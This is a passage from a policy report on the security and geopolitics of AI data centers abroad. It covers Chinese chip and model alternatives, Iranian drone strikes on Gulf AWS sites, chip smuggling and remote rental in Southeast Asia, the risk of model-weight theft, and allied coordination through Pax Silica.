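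The comparison also understates Nvidia's lead in two ways. The 910C has no native support for 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, which is common in AI, so the power gap is about twice as wide in work that relies on it. And Nvidia claims that its new Rubin chips do 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as the Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200.

### Chinese cloud services

Chinese cloud companies are already well established in many host countries. Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent have built data centers in the Gulf over nearly a decade, according to The Week's *How the Gulf has emerged the newest battleground in global AI race* (2026), and these still operate even as Gulf AI companies turn to American partners. Alibaba also runs data centers in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and Huawei and Tencent have cloud regions in Brazil. India is again the exception, because Alibaba closed its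 Mumbai cloud region in 2024.

These services are a real alternative for storage, payments and ordinary business software, but a weaker one for AI, because a Chinese cloud company still needs AI chips. Nvidia's chips fall under the November license rules, and Huawei's are scarce, so the company would have to compete for them with customers in China. A Malaysian bank could therefore switch from Amazon to Alibaba and still be subject to Washington's control over its AI computing.

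Whoever builds first may still gain a lasting advantage. In *AI Geoeconomics*, a paper for Rice University's Baker Institute, Collins and Bronk (2025) call America's failure to compete in 5G equipment one of its biggest technology policy mistakes in 25 years. They cite an estimate that removing Huawei equipment from Germany's networks would cost nearly $2.5 billion. The comparison only partly fits AI chips. Operators replace them every few years, which gives host countries regular chances to switch suppliers, although the software written for those chips is harder to replace.

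### Models that a host can download

Models are the easiest layer to get from China. Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models, so a host country can download one, adapt it to local languages and run it on its own computers. The developer can't withdraw the copy, and no foreign company needs to see the data users enter.

In 2026 the White House made turning to China more attractive by briefly barring foreigners from the most advanced American models, before reversing the decision. In July, Rubio told diplomats to push back against talk of a "kill switch" in American technology, according to *Marco Rubio tells diplomats to play down talk of American tech* (2026), a Reuters report published by The Star. A government that depended on one of the barred models for public services would have good reason to keep a downloaded Chinese model as a backup.

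A host country wouldn't need many chips to run a large AI model. A model the size of the largest K2 Horizon takes up about 750 gigabytes. Each Ascend 910C has 128 gigabytes of memory, so six chips could hold the model and eight would leave some room for users' data. At eight chips each, the 3,000 chips in Malaysia's withdrawn announcement could run about 375 copies. That could be enough for many government offices, but far too few for a national AI industry.

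A host country that uses Chinese models still depends on its chip suppliers, since most of those models will run on Nvidia hardware. Models also become outdated quickly, so if Chinese companies stopped publishing weights, the host would keep its existing model but soon fall behind. Some Chinese models also avoid subjects that are politically sensitive in China, and further training can only partly correct this.

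### Loans, solar panels and power grids

China is a stronger supplier of electricity equipment than of chips. It makes more than 80% of the world's solar panels and most of its batteries, and host countries can buy them without an American license. Masdar's solar and battery plant in Abu Dhabi will use Chinese panels and batteries. A host that buys only American chips may therefore still power them with Chinese equipment.

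Chinese companies also own and build power grids abroad. State Grid, the Chinese state utility, controls one of Brazil's largest electricity companies. In 2023, it won a contract to build a long transmission line from the northeast, where existing lines are sometimes full. The line could make more power available to data centers at either end.

Collins and Bronk worry that this gives China leverage. They count 147 power plants in Southeast Asia that Chinese-linked companies could influence, and propose that the United States and its allies finance data centers and power plants together. The count identifies where China might be able to interfere, but it isn't evidence that China has done so. A Chinese owner that cut off an American data center would put its other foreign power investments at risk.

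Chinese state banks often lend for such projects. This helps countries such as Indonesia and Brazil more than the Gulf states, which have plenty of their own money. China can finance and equip much of a data center apart from its computers, including the building and its power supply, but the host would still face the shortage of chips.

### Do American restrictions push hosts toward China?

Nvidia's Jensen Huang has said American export policy has "already largely backfired", according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. Huang was talking about China, where Nvidia says its share of the AI chip market has fallen from about 95% to zero. Many opponents of export controls expect something similar in the host countries.

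China is a poor guide to what would happen elsewhere, though. Huawei is a Chinese company, and the government tells Chinese buyers to favor it. Thai or Saudi buyers are under no such instruction, and would be competing with Chinese buyers for the same chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that Huawei is "falling further behind" and that controls should therefore stay. It forecast that the best American chips would go from about five times as powerful as Huawei's to 17 times by 2027.

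Malaysia's experience gives each side some support. The government was leaning toward Huawei two months before the November rules, so they can't have been the reason, although fear of future restrictions may have been. One person familiar with the government's discussions told Bloomberg that the government saw the choice as purely commercial. Washington's 2025 warning about the 910C evidently didn't decide Malaysia's choice. The United States got its companies into the project only after it offered money and access to chips.

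American restrictions probably make host countries more interested in Chinese technology, but for now hosts can adopt it only on a small scale. A government can build a modest system with Huawei chips and a Chinese model, and keep running it if Washington objects. Such a system would pass the independence test for essential public services. No host could replace the American chips planned for a gigawatt campus, so the United States can set strict terms for large projects without losing many of them to Huawei.

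This could change by 2030. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Huawei would make 12 million to 18 million H100-equivalents that year. If it exported a tenth of them, foreign buyers would receive more computing power from Huawei alone than all Chinese chipmakers produce in 2026. American restrictions that do the United States little harm now could then help Huawei find customers, especially among governments that had already learned to use its software.

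The best evidence would be a yearly count of the Chinese AI chips that reach each host country, converted into H100-equivalents. Ordinary customs records may not provide this count, because they usually group AI servers with other computers. The count would also need to separate chips that Chinese cloud companies install for their own customers from those that host countries buy for themselves.

Chinese exports of 10,000 H100-equivalents a year would supply a few showcase projects. Exports of 88,000 would match the first batch of chips that Washington approved for Humain and use about 8% of China's 2026 output. Exports of several hundred thousand could equip a large campus every year, and the argument that China has too few chips to sell would no longer hold.

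A large rise in Huawei's exports wouldn't prove that American restrictions had caused it, because the company would sell more abroad anyway as its production grew. A better test would be to compare countries. Local companies in Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil need American licenses. If sales rose much faster there than in similar countries without that requirement, the restrictions would probably be part of the reason.

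## How safe AI data centers are in host countries

China can't yet equip a large campus, so most of the AI equipment in host countries will be American for the next few years, and much of it will run American models. An enemy could attack the sites, Chinese companies could use chips that Washington wants to deny them, spies could copy a model's weights, and the host government could demand access. The risk of attack is greatest in the Gulf, which is within range of Iran's missiles. Many of the known cases of Chinese companies getting American chips abroad come from Southeast Asia.

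### Attack

On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the UAE, and a strike near a third, in Bahrain, damaged it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). The strikes damaged the buildings and cut the power, and water from the fire-suppression systems caused further damage.

Cloud companies divide each region into "availability zones", separate data centers that can take over from one another after a fire or a power cut. The attack disabled two of the three zones in the UAE at once. According to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, the standard backup plans failed because they were designed for the loss of only one zone.

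Drone activity disrupted AWS service in Bahrain again later in March, according to Capacity's *AWS Bahrain outage linked to drone activity* (2026), and in April the whole AWS region there went offline. In July, Iran said it had fired missiles at two Amazon sites in Bahrain, and satellite images showed damage to both, according to a Bloomberg report in the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah.

Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026) reports that Amazon suspended billing while it made repairs. Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*, reports that in September Amazon gave up on recovering anything stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the three Emirati zones. More than six months after the first strikes, it was still working on the other two Emirati zones and had given no date for reopening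 either region.

*AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that most customers of those data centers had already moved their work elsewhere, using backups or data they could still reach. In *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* (Jones, 2026), a computer scientist says that keeping a copy in another region is the cheapest protection. But customers who chose a local data center to comply with laws on where data must stay may be the most exposed.

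AI developers would find it harder to recover than these customers did. A bank can restore its records on ordinary servers, which Amazon has all over the world. A developer that lost a cluster of 100,000 AI chips would have to find 100,000 more while its competitors were looking for chips too. If it had been copying the unfinished model to another continent, it would lose only a little of its training, but it might still wait months for a new cluster.

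#### Insurers and investors

Ordinary commercial insurance doesn't cover war, so owners have to buy separate policies. *The cost of ‘war insurance’ in the Gulf has risen 1,900%* (Hoffman, 2026) reports that a $100 million policy in the Gulf cost $5 million a year in early April, up from $250,000 before the war. The most coverage a developer could buy for one property fell from $3 billion before the war to about $100 million in April. The share of the $30 billion Stargate UAE cluster that an owner could insure therefore fell from about a tenth to about a third of 1%.

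Full insurance for Stargate UAE would have cost $1.5 billion a year at April's rate of 5%, if an insurer had been willing to sell it. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assumed premiums of 0.5% to 1% when they estimated how war would affect the UAE's competitiveness, so their estimate may be too optimistic. But April's prices reflected the first weeks of fighting and may have fallen since. A Gulf government could also promise to cover the losses itself.

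In Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026), Joe Dominguez, who runs the American power company Constellation, asked who would insure a $20 billion site "that can be taken out by a $5,000 drone". Constellation sells electricity to American data centers and gains if they stay in the United States, but the insurance market in April confirmed his concern.

Investors have reacted less uniformly. The developer Pure Data Centre Group paused its investment decisions in the Middle East, according to The Next Web. In September, an adviser to data center operators told Bloomberg that the war had not deterred local investors, but that some international ones were waiting. Around the same time, Amazon said it would provide up to 50 MW in Saudi Arabia by 2028, despite its losses in the UAE and Bahrain.

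OpenAI still had not signed a lease at the Abu Dhabi campus in mid-September, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. OpenAI has also cut back its plans for Stargate sites in other countries, so the Iran war may not be the main reason. Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans*, calls it misguided to treat the strikes as the end of the region's ambitions. Construction in Abu Dhabi so far supports that view, but the buildings will be of little use until a customer installs chips in them.

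#### What hardening costs

Better security above ground is affordable. A consultant quoted in Guidepost Solutions' *The Next AI Arms Race Is About Fortifying DataCenters* puts advanced security at up to 5% of construction costs. The World Economic Forum (2026) cites an average American construction cost of $11.7 million per megawatt, excluding the computers. On a 1 GW site, 5% would be about $585 million, or roughly $76 million a year over the life of the buildings, which is less than 1% of what the site costs to run. Security measures at this price, such as fences, stronger doors and drone detection, help against intruders and car bombs but won't stop a cruise missile.

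A bunker developer told Jones that building underground costs about twice as much per square foot as building above ground. The developer thought an underground shell the size of an average data center might cost $200 million. Ten such shells would cost less than 5% of the $44 billion needed for a gigawatt site. The extra time is a bigger problem, because an underground data center takes more than three years to build, compared with one and a half to three years above ground.

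A bunker also protects the chips better than it protects the cooling and power equipment they need to run. The cooling system has to release heat to the outside air, and transformers and power lines usually stand in the open. Brookings points out that an attacker can take a large cluster offline by disabling its cooling, transformers or generators. The chips would survive, but they could sit idle while the owner waited for new transformers.

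The UAE is therefore also considering missile interceptors and jamming equipment. Stargate UAE is near Al Dhafra Air Base, according to The Straits Times. The base hosts American troops and has been attacked during the war, so the data center may be better protected there but also more exposed to attack. Jesse Marks argues that data centers are no more vulnerable than the refineries and desalination plants that Gulf states have defended for decades. Brookings is less confident that air defenses can stop repeated swarms of cheap drones.

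Other host countries are safer from attack. Malaysia and Brazil face no comparable threat. India's risk is in between, because Reliance's campus at Jamnagar is within missile range of Pakistan, and the two countries exchanged missile and drone strikes in May 2025.

### Diversion and remote use

Chinese companies have obtained American computing power in Southeast Asia both by smuggling chips to China and by renting chips that stay where they are. Renting was mostly legal until November 2026.

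In early 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that had gone to Malaysia, in a case involving about $390 million of equipment. That November, American prosecutors charged four people with sending about 400 Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. The total number of chips smuggled to China is uncertain but much larger than these prosecutions suggest. The Center for a New American Security estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips there in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000.

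Some chips are becoming harder to smuggle. Brookings notes that people can carry single processors such as the H100 but would struggle to steal the largest specialized systems. Nvidia's 72-chip racks weigh more than a ton and need liquid cooling, so a smuggler would need a suitable building to run them in.

Renting can involve just as many chips. The Wall Street Journal reported that in March 2025, engineers from a Chinese company brought their training data to Malaysia in person and used about 300 rented Nvidia servers there. INF Tech's use of 2,300 chips in Indonesia was similar in scale, and Tencent's arrangement in Japan was several times larger.

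The case that has caused Malaysia the most trouble is in Johor. *Malaysia to warn data centres over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix, a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed, ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data center owned by the Malaysian company YTL. If the report is right, Alibaba could use the chips without moving them out of Malaysia, and the arrangement may have been legal at the time. Megaspeed says it takes its obligations under American export law extremely seriously.

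Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on November 12 that the government had no plans to investigate Speedmatrix, because he couldn't see which law would apply if the company had bought the chips for its own data centers. Twelve days later, after Washington blacklisted the company, the government said it would advise Malaysian data centers not to serve Speedmatrix, though it had not found that the company had broken Malaysian law.

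#### Malaysia's plan for a monitoring law

Malaysia has controlled exports of American AI chips since 2025, but those controls don't cover foreign customers who use the chips remotely. The government is considering a law to monitor data centers and their use of advanced chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). Companies that want to build a data center would have to disclose its location, its operator and the number of GPUs they plan to bring in.

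A count of GPUs would help inspectors notice missing chips, but not find out who was using the rest. To enforce the American limits on renting, Malaysia would also need the names of large customers and their parent companies. Johari's description of the plan did not include these. The task is manageable, since only 55 of Malaysia's 117 approved data centers were operating in November.

Location tracking has the same limitation. In December 2025, Nvidia said it had developed optional software that can estimate where a chip is. The software could expose a smuggled chip but not a forbidden rental, because a rented chip stays in its recorded location. Catching a forbidden rental depends on the operator checking its customers and reporting honestly on them.

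A scandal at Nvidia in November 2026 drew more attention to these weaknesses just as Washington introduced its new license rules. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nvidia, China, and Chip Export Controls*, the rules try to close some of the gaps China has exploited, but questions about enforcement remain. Dent (2026), in *The Gulf Is America's Next AI Security Test*, expects similar problems in the Gulf, where China could gain access through a contractor or cloud customer without the data center's owner knowing. Dent's warning isn't based on a known case as large as those in Southeast Asia.

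### Theft of model weights

A site that trains frontier models is a more valuable target for theft than one that only runs finished models, because it also holds the data and software used to build new models. A thief with access to that material could learn how to build later models, whereas competitors will overtake a stolen finished model within months.

Training sites are also harder to secure. The software at an inference site rarely changes, so the developer can restrict it tightly and keep the weights encrypted except while the chips are using them. Researchers at a training site constantly change their code and look inside the model, so more people need access. An intruder could also tamper with a model before its release, and Brookings lists manipulation of AI systems among the dangers of covert access.

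Limiting how much data can leave the building helps protect a model from theft. A thousand-word answer takes up about six kilobytes, so the largest K2 Horizon model, at 750 gigabytes, is the size of about 125 million answers. If an inference site sends out only what its users need, a theft over the network would either take a long time or cause an obvious jump in traffic. A training site serves no outside users and could set a stricter limit, but it also has to send copies of the model abroad in case of a missile attack, which gives thieves another way to reach the model.

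Limits on network traffic don't stop someone who can walk up to the machines. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) identified 38 ways to steal a model, including bribing or threatening employees and getting physical access to equipment. A host country's intelligence service has an advantage in both. It can pressure local guards and technicians, or their families, and may be able to inspect equipment on its way into the country. The developer can bring its own staff and seal the racks, but it still has to rely on the host country's police.

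RAND also concluded in 2024 that no AI company could yet reliably stop a determined attack by the most capable states, and that the necessary security would take years to develop. Some developers have improved their defenses since, but the theft of weights is still a serious risk even at a data center in Texas, and a foreign site adds to that risk.

### What a host government can demand

A host government may not need to steal what it can legally order the operator to hand over. In August 2010, the UAE announced it would suspend BlackBerry's messaging services, whose encryption kept the authorities from reading messages. It dropped the threat two months later, saying the services now complied with its rules. The public never learned exactly what BlackBerry had agreed to. Saudi Arabia and India put similar pressure on the company.

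India's Information Technology Act allows the government to order whoever runs a computer system to help decrypt information, and anyone who refuses can be imprisoned for up to seven years. Governments can also act against a company's local employees. In 2016, Brazilian police arrested a Facebook vice president because WhatsApp had not handed over messages in a drug case. A court released the executive the next day.

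Under the same powers, a court or security agency might ask an AI data center's operator for chatbot conversations, a company's files or, in an extreme case, the model itself. If customers hold their encryption keys abroad, the operator has little readable data to hand over. This works well for stored files, but an AI model has to work on decrypted data, so customers would also need confidential computing.

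A draft law that Saudi Arabia's technology regulator published in April 2025 would allow "data embassies", data centers on Saudi soil that follow another country's law. An American company could then challenge a demand for data under rules it knows. The Saudi state would still control the land and the power lines, and it could repeal the law.

Customers can face government demands for their data even in countries allied with the United States. In early 2025, Apple withdrew its strongest cloud encryption from Britain after the British government reportedly ordered it to provide access to users' data. American operators also remain subject to American demands for data they store abroad, so a customer using one in Abu Dhabi may face demands from both the Emirati and American governments.

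#### What the Gulf agreements promise

The agreements that gave the Gulf its chips are mostly meant to keep China out. In return for advanced American technology, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centers, according to The Straits Times. The White House said in May 2025 that the UAE had also promised to prevent diversion and to bring its national security regulations closer to America's. In November, Saudi Arabia signed an AI partnership that the White House said would protect American technology from foreign influence. When the Commerce Department approved chips for G42 and Humain the same month, it required both companies to meet security and reporting conditions.

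These public summaries include no limit on what Emirati or Saudi authorities may demand from an operator. They also don't specify who will inspect the data centers or how often. Dent argues that diplomatic assurances about G42 are not enough, and that someone independent must verify its ownership, partnerships and operations. Washington instead eased its controls on the UAE in 2026, which has allowed G42 to buy advanced chips without seeking approval each time, according to Bloomberg.

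### Would the same data center be safer in America?

Data centers in the United States face sabotage and theft too. In 2021, the FBI arrested a Texas man who was planning to blow up an Amazon data center in Virginia. In January 2026, a jury in San Francisco convicted a former Google engineer of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centers to benefit China. The FBI has been contacting data center operators more often about physical and digital threats, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats*.

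Distance also protects the United States less than it once did. In June 2025, Ukraine hid drones in trucks and used them to hit bombers deep inside Russia. Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* predicts that very large campuses will become high-value targets. The Carnegie scholar Sam Winter-Levy warned in Fortune's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain signal a new* (2026) that attacks would spread beyond the Middle East. Even so, to hit Abilene repeatedly, as Iran hit Bahrain, a country would need long-range missiles and a willingness to go to war with the United States on American soil.

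Some of these risks depend on where the data center is, and others on who runs it.

| Risk | Effect of building in the United States instead | Effect of having an American company run the foreign site |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | Removes most of the danger from missiles, but not from saboteurs | None, or a higher risk if the enemy is targeting American companies |
| Diversion and remote use | Makes smuggling harder, though operators still have to know their customers | Large reduction, because the operator can check customers and has a lot to lose |
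| Theft of weights | Removes the host's intelligence service, but not hackers or disloyal employees | Some reduction if the company also controls the staff and the encryption keys |
| Host-government demands | Replaces the host's law with American law | Little, because the building and local staff remain under the host's law |

American operators are most useful in Malaysia, where the main danger is an unknown customer. They offer little protection in the Gulf and may attract attacks. Iran said it struck Amazon because of the company's support for the American military, and its Revolutionary Guard later called the regional facilities of 18 American companies "legitimate targets", as Hoffman reports. Local ownership might not help either, since Iran has also threatened G42's Stargate UAE.

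## What US allies can add or withhold

American companies design the best AI chips, but they rely on allies to manufacture them. European and Japanese companies also make much of the equipment that supplies data centers with power. Allied governments run banks that lend to foreign projects, and several have good sites for data centers. Their choices affect how much a host country can build and whether American companies need to build there.

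### Which supplies a host can't replace

Chip production has more than 50 points where a single region controls over 65% of the world market, according to *Pax Silica*, an analysis of chip diplomacy by Spain's Elcano Royal Institute. Only some of these points give an ally power over a host country.

| Supply | Main allied companies or lenders | Where else a host could turn |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing of the best AI chips | TSMC in Taiwan | China, for small numbers of slower chips |
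| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea | Micron in the United States; a little from China |
| Machines that print the finest circuits | ASML in the Netherlands | Nowhere |
| Ultra-pure chipmaking materials | Several Japanese companies | China, mostly for older kinds of chip |
| Large gas turbines | Siemens Energy in Germany, Mitsubishi Heavy Industries in Japan | GE Vernova in the United States; China for smaller models |
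| Transformers and other grid equipment | European, Japanese and South Korean companies | China |
| Public loans and guarantees | Japan, South Korea, Canada and European countries | Chinese state banks |

A host country buys few of the chipmaking supplies directly, because an Nvidia server arrives with its Taiwanese processors and South Korean memory inside. American license rules cover the whole machine, so TSMC can't supply a Malaysian company that Washington has refused a license. Taiwan could in theory block a sale that Washington had approved, but TSMC would then lose business from Nvidia, one of its biggest customers.

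Allies influence hosts more through what they refuse to sell to China. ASML is the only company that sells extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest circuits, and the Dutch government has never let it ship one to China. Chinese foundries use older machines that need more steps to print such circuits and spoil more chips. By the end of 2025, Chinese engineers had reportedly built a prototype EUV machine but had not yet made working chips with it.

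Chinese memory makers also depend partly on foreign machines, and Epoch AI's forecasts for Huawei in 2030 vary widely with how much memory China can make. Dutch, Japanese and South Korean export decisions may therefore do more than any Malaysian policy to determine when Malaysia could fill a large campus with Huawei chips.

Host countries buy power equipment directly, and an allied government could block a turbine sale without involving Washington. Long waiting lists also let the manufacturers choose their customers. But a host that lost access to allied equipment could still buy solar panels, batteries, transformers and smaller gas turbines from China. Its data centers would probably open later and cost more, but it could still run them.

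### What Pax Silica commits its members to

Pax Silica is the main group through which Washington coordinates with these countries on AI supply chains, from minerals to data centers. The State Department launched it in December 2025 with seven signatories: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 it had 25, according to *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline by the Washington think tank ITIF.

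Qatar, the UAE and India joined Pax Silica in early 2026. Saudi Arabia, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil had not joined by late November. Taiwan and the Netherlands have the tightest hold on advanced chip production but have made the weakest formal commitments. Taiwan is only an observer, and the Netherlands takes part without having signed for itself, although the EU signed in June, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026).

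The founding declaration is not legally binding, as Singapore's digital ministry has said (MDDI, 2025), and the Elcano Royal Institute found no new chip policy in it. Members say they intend to cooperate on investment security and on protecting sensitive technology.

Published versions of the Pax Silica Declaration differ in their wording on data centers. In the Australian Department of Industry's version, *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), the signatories seek to build "trusted information networks", including data centers. The version in NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* has "only trusted information networks", free from the control of countries or entities of concern. A government that buys from Huawei could sign the Australian version more comfortably.

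#### The November 2026 agreement

On November 15, 2026, the seven founders signed the San Francisco Declaration with India, Qatar and the UAE. Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact* (2026) described it as a step by Israel, the UAE and Qatar toward closer cooperation with Washington.

The ten governments agreed on a common way to identify the technologies and infrastructure they need to protect, according to the Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026). The technologies are those that would give a hostile country a military, intelligence or economic advantage. The infrastructure category covers ports, energy networks and communications systems, among other things, and is broad enough to include an AI data center and its power lines. The governments also called for stronger enforcement of their national rules and proposed five working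 groups, including one on supply chains and one on security.

The agreement imposes no immediate trade restrictions, as Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) points out, and it doesn't settle who will carry out its commitments or pay for them. In March the State Department said it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica Fund, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of this Congress had provided or the department had spent. The fund is mainly for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains. If all of it went to AI data centers, it would pay for about 6 MW at Epoch AI's price of $44 billion per gigawatt.

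#### Membership and non-alignment

Membership in Pax Silica has so far done little to change a country's non-alignment. Singapore and Kazakhstan belong to both Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025. The UAE gave up more in its 2025 chip agreement, in which it agreed to cut its AI ties with China, than in either declaration. When India joined Pax Silica, the Carnegie Endowment noted that membership did not yet carry licensing requirements, and expected that American technology would have to compete with Indian alternatives.

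The Elcano Royal Institute expects a sharper division between "allies" and "clients". Allies would become part of the American supply chain, while clients could buy chips on American terms but would have lower priority in a crisis. The November license rule doesn't fully follow this division. Four days after Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration, its local companies needed licenses for advanced chips, as did local companies in Malaysia and Brazil, which aren't members. Washington evidently judges the risk of diversion separately from membership. A severe chip shortage, such as one caused by a war over Taiwan, would better test whether members get priority.

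Membership could become less attractive if China began to punish countries for it. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, calls the signatories "an exclusive small circle".

American demands could also put governments off. In May 2026, the head of a Philippine development agency said that Washington had asked for a planned Pax Silica industrial zone to operate under American law, with diplomatic immunity for American staff, and that the Philippines had refused. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official in charge of Pax Silica, denied seeking immunity.

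Pax Silica is also unlikely to produce shared safety rules for AI models. In June 2026, nearly three dozen countries signed a separate statement that favors pro-growth policies over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). An American testing requirement would therefore probably apply to a model trained in Abu Dhabi only if an American company owned it or someone offered it to American users.

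### Joint finance for data centers and power plants

Collins and Bronk want the United States and its allies to finance data centers and the power plants that supply them as a single package, a plan they call "Datacenters and Dynamos". The money would come from export credit agencies, public lenders that help foreign customers buy a country's goods. For example, an American agency might guarantee a loan for servers in Indonesia while a Japanese agency financed the turbines.

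Collins and Bronk draw their main argument from 5G. The United States urged its allies not to buy Huawei equipment, but no American company made a competitive alternative, so American officials recommended Swedish and Finnish suppliers. By then many networks already relied on Huawei. They cite an estimate that 80% of phone calls in Mexico go through a Huawei device. They also recount a Le Monde report that servers at the African Union's Chinese-built headquarters in Ethiopia sent large amounts of data to Shanghai every night. They want allied equipment in place before host countries make similar choices about AI.

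An older precedent dates from 1941, when Washington wanted to end German ownership of Bolivia's main airline. Over about nine months, it helped the Bolivian government buy out the German owners at a fair price, replaced the German managers and financed new aircraft. Washington made a much milder attempt to compete with money in 2026, when it offered Malaysia $50 million, but Malaysia kept Huawei.

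The 5G comparison is weaker for AI because American companies already lead the market. Public loans could support data centers that Microsoft or Amazon would have built anyway.

Joint finance would change little in the richest host countries. South Korea's state power company led construction of the UAE's Barakah nuclear plant, and its export credit bank lent about $2.5 billion of the roughly $24 billion cost. Abu Dhabi provided most of the money. An ally can thus combine equipment with public lending, but a Gulf government may not need the loan.

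Poorer hosts would benefit more, but several problems remain:

- **Competing promises.** In trade deals in 2025, Japan promised $550 billion of investment in the United States and South Korea promised $350 billion. Public lenders in both countries may have less left for Indonesia or Brazil.
- **Fuel.** Britain, Canada and other countries pledged in 2021 to end most public finance for fossil fuel projects abroad, so they would find it hard to back a gas plant.
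- **Time.** A power plant often takes longer to build than a data center, and a loan doesn't move a buyer up the waiting list for turbines.
- **Debt.** If the data center closes early, the host may still have to repay the loan for its power plant.

Transmission lines may be the best use of the money. They would still serve homes and factories if the data center closed, and neither Brazil nor India can get all of its existing renewable power to the cities that need it.

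### Allied countries as alternative sites

American companies that want to build abroad can also choose an allied country, such as Finland or Canada. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule put every country in the table below in its group of 18 close allies, and none is among the five countries where local companies need licenses under the November 2026 rule.

| Site | Power | Speed | Security |
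|---|---|---|---|
| Norway, Sweden, Finland | Cheap hydropower in the north; nuclear power in Sweden and Finland | Good for sites of a few hundred megawatts; slower where the grid is full | NATO members, but within range of Russian missiles |
| Canada | Hydropower in Quebec and British Columbia; gas in Alberta | Some provinces ration large grid connections | About as safe from attack as the United States |
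| Japan | High prices and heavy reliance on imported fuel | Waits of several years for power near Tokyo | US treaty ally, but within range of Chinese and North Korean missiles |
| Australia | Plenty of sun, wind and land, but aging coal plants | Delays in building transmission lines | Far from likely attackers, but reliant on long undersea cables |

Canada is the best of these sites for training a frontier model, because it combines cheap power with low risk. But it can't connect every proposed project. In 2025, Alberta's grid operator had requests from large data centers for more than 16,000 MW and limited new connections to 1,200 MW through 2028. Developers can avoid the limit by building their own gas plants, but they face the same shortage of turbines as in Texas. In Quebec, large projects need the provincial government's approval to connect.

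Norway's surplus hydropower is also limited. In recent years the country has exported roughly 10 to 18 terawatt-hours more electricity a year than it imported, equivalent to a continuous supply of one to two gigawatts. One or two campuses with 1 GW of computers each could use most of that surplus. Norwegian voters already complain that power exports raise their bills, and might object to a large data center for the same reason. Smaller projects are easier. In 2025, Microsoft agreed to pay $6.2 billion to rent computing capacity at a planned 230 MW site in Narvik, in the far north.

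The State Department has shown more interest in Norway's money and minerals than in its hydropower. In an interview for *US to announce Norway’s inclusion in Pax Silica group* (Banjo, 2026), Helberg called the country's sovereign wealth fund and mineral reserves important. The Norwegian government's *Norway Joins the Pax Silica Initiative* likewise emphasizes economic security and cooperation on technology.

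Together, the Nordic countries, Canada and Australia could probably host several gigawatts of AI capacity for American companies over the next few years. That would be enough to replace Stargate UAE, and possibly the rest of the Abu Dhabi campus, but it is small compared with the roughly 15 GW a year that the United States may add. Japan is too expensive to be a good substitute, but it is a good place to serve Japanese customers.

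A developer that needs only a few hundred megawatts therefore has little reason to accept the Gulf's risk of attack, unless it also wants Gulf money or customers. President Trump's proposed tax could remove the allies' advantage, because his threat covered them too.

### Three policies and their effects

Allies could join American restrictions, make joint loans with security conditions, or keep selling while Washington acts alone. No government has tried any of these policies in full, so their effects on the Gulf, Malaysia and Brazil are inferences from what each lacks.

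#### Allies restrict together

The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could stop servicing advanced chipmaking machines in China, and American allies could apply Washington's rental limits to their own cloud companies. Huawei would then have fewer chips to export, so all three regions would find it harder to pass the independence test.

Little would change in the Gulf at first. American companies could still use data centers there, so the UAE would do as well as before on the site test. G42 could keep developing models with the chips Washington licensed, but it would have less bargaining power when it asked for more.

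Malaysia would remain a good site for American cloud companies. It has already lost much of its Chinese business because of the November rule, and Chinese customers would find it harder to go to a Japanese provider instead, as Tencent did. Malaysian developers would be worse off, because they need licenses for Nvidia chips and would be less likely to get Huawei chips.

Brazil would lose more of its options, since it is more open to Chinese suppliers than the other two. TikTok's data center could continue if the United States kept its exemption for recommendation software and the center's supplier got a license. Local developers would depend even more on American cloud companies.

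This policy would be expensive for the allies. China accounted for about 36% of ASML's sales in 2024, and in June 2026 some Dutch officials and industry representatives worried about further restrictions. China could also retaliate. It refines almost 90% of the world's rare earths, according to the Elcano Royal Institute, and in 2023 it restricted exports of gallium and germanium, which are also used in chipmaking.

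#### Allies finance together under security conditions

Loans would matter least in the UAE and Qatar, which can pay for their own buildings and power plants. They would be more useful to Saudi Arabia because Humain is far short of the money it needs even for buildings and power equipment. Allied lenders could help the country pass the site test sooner.

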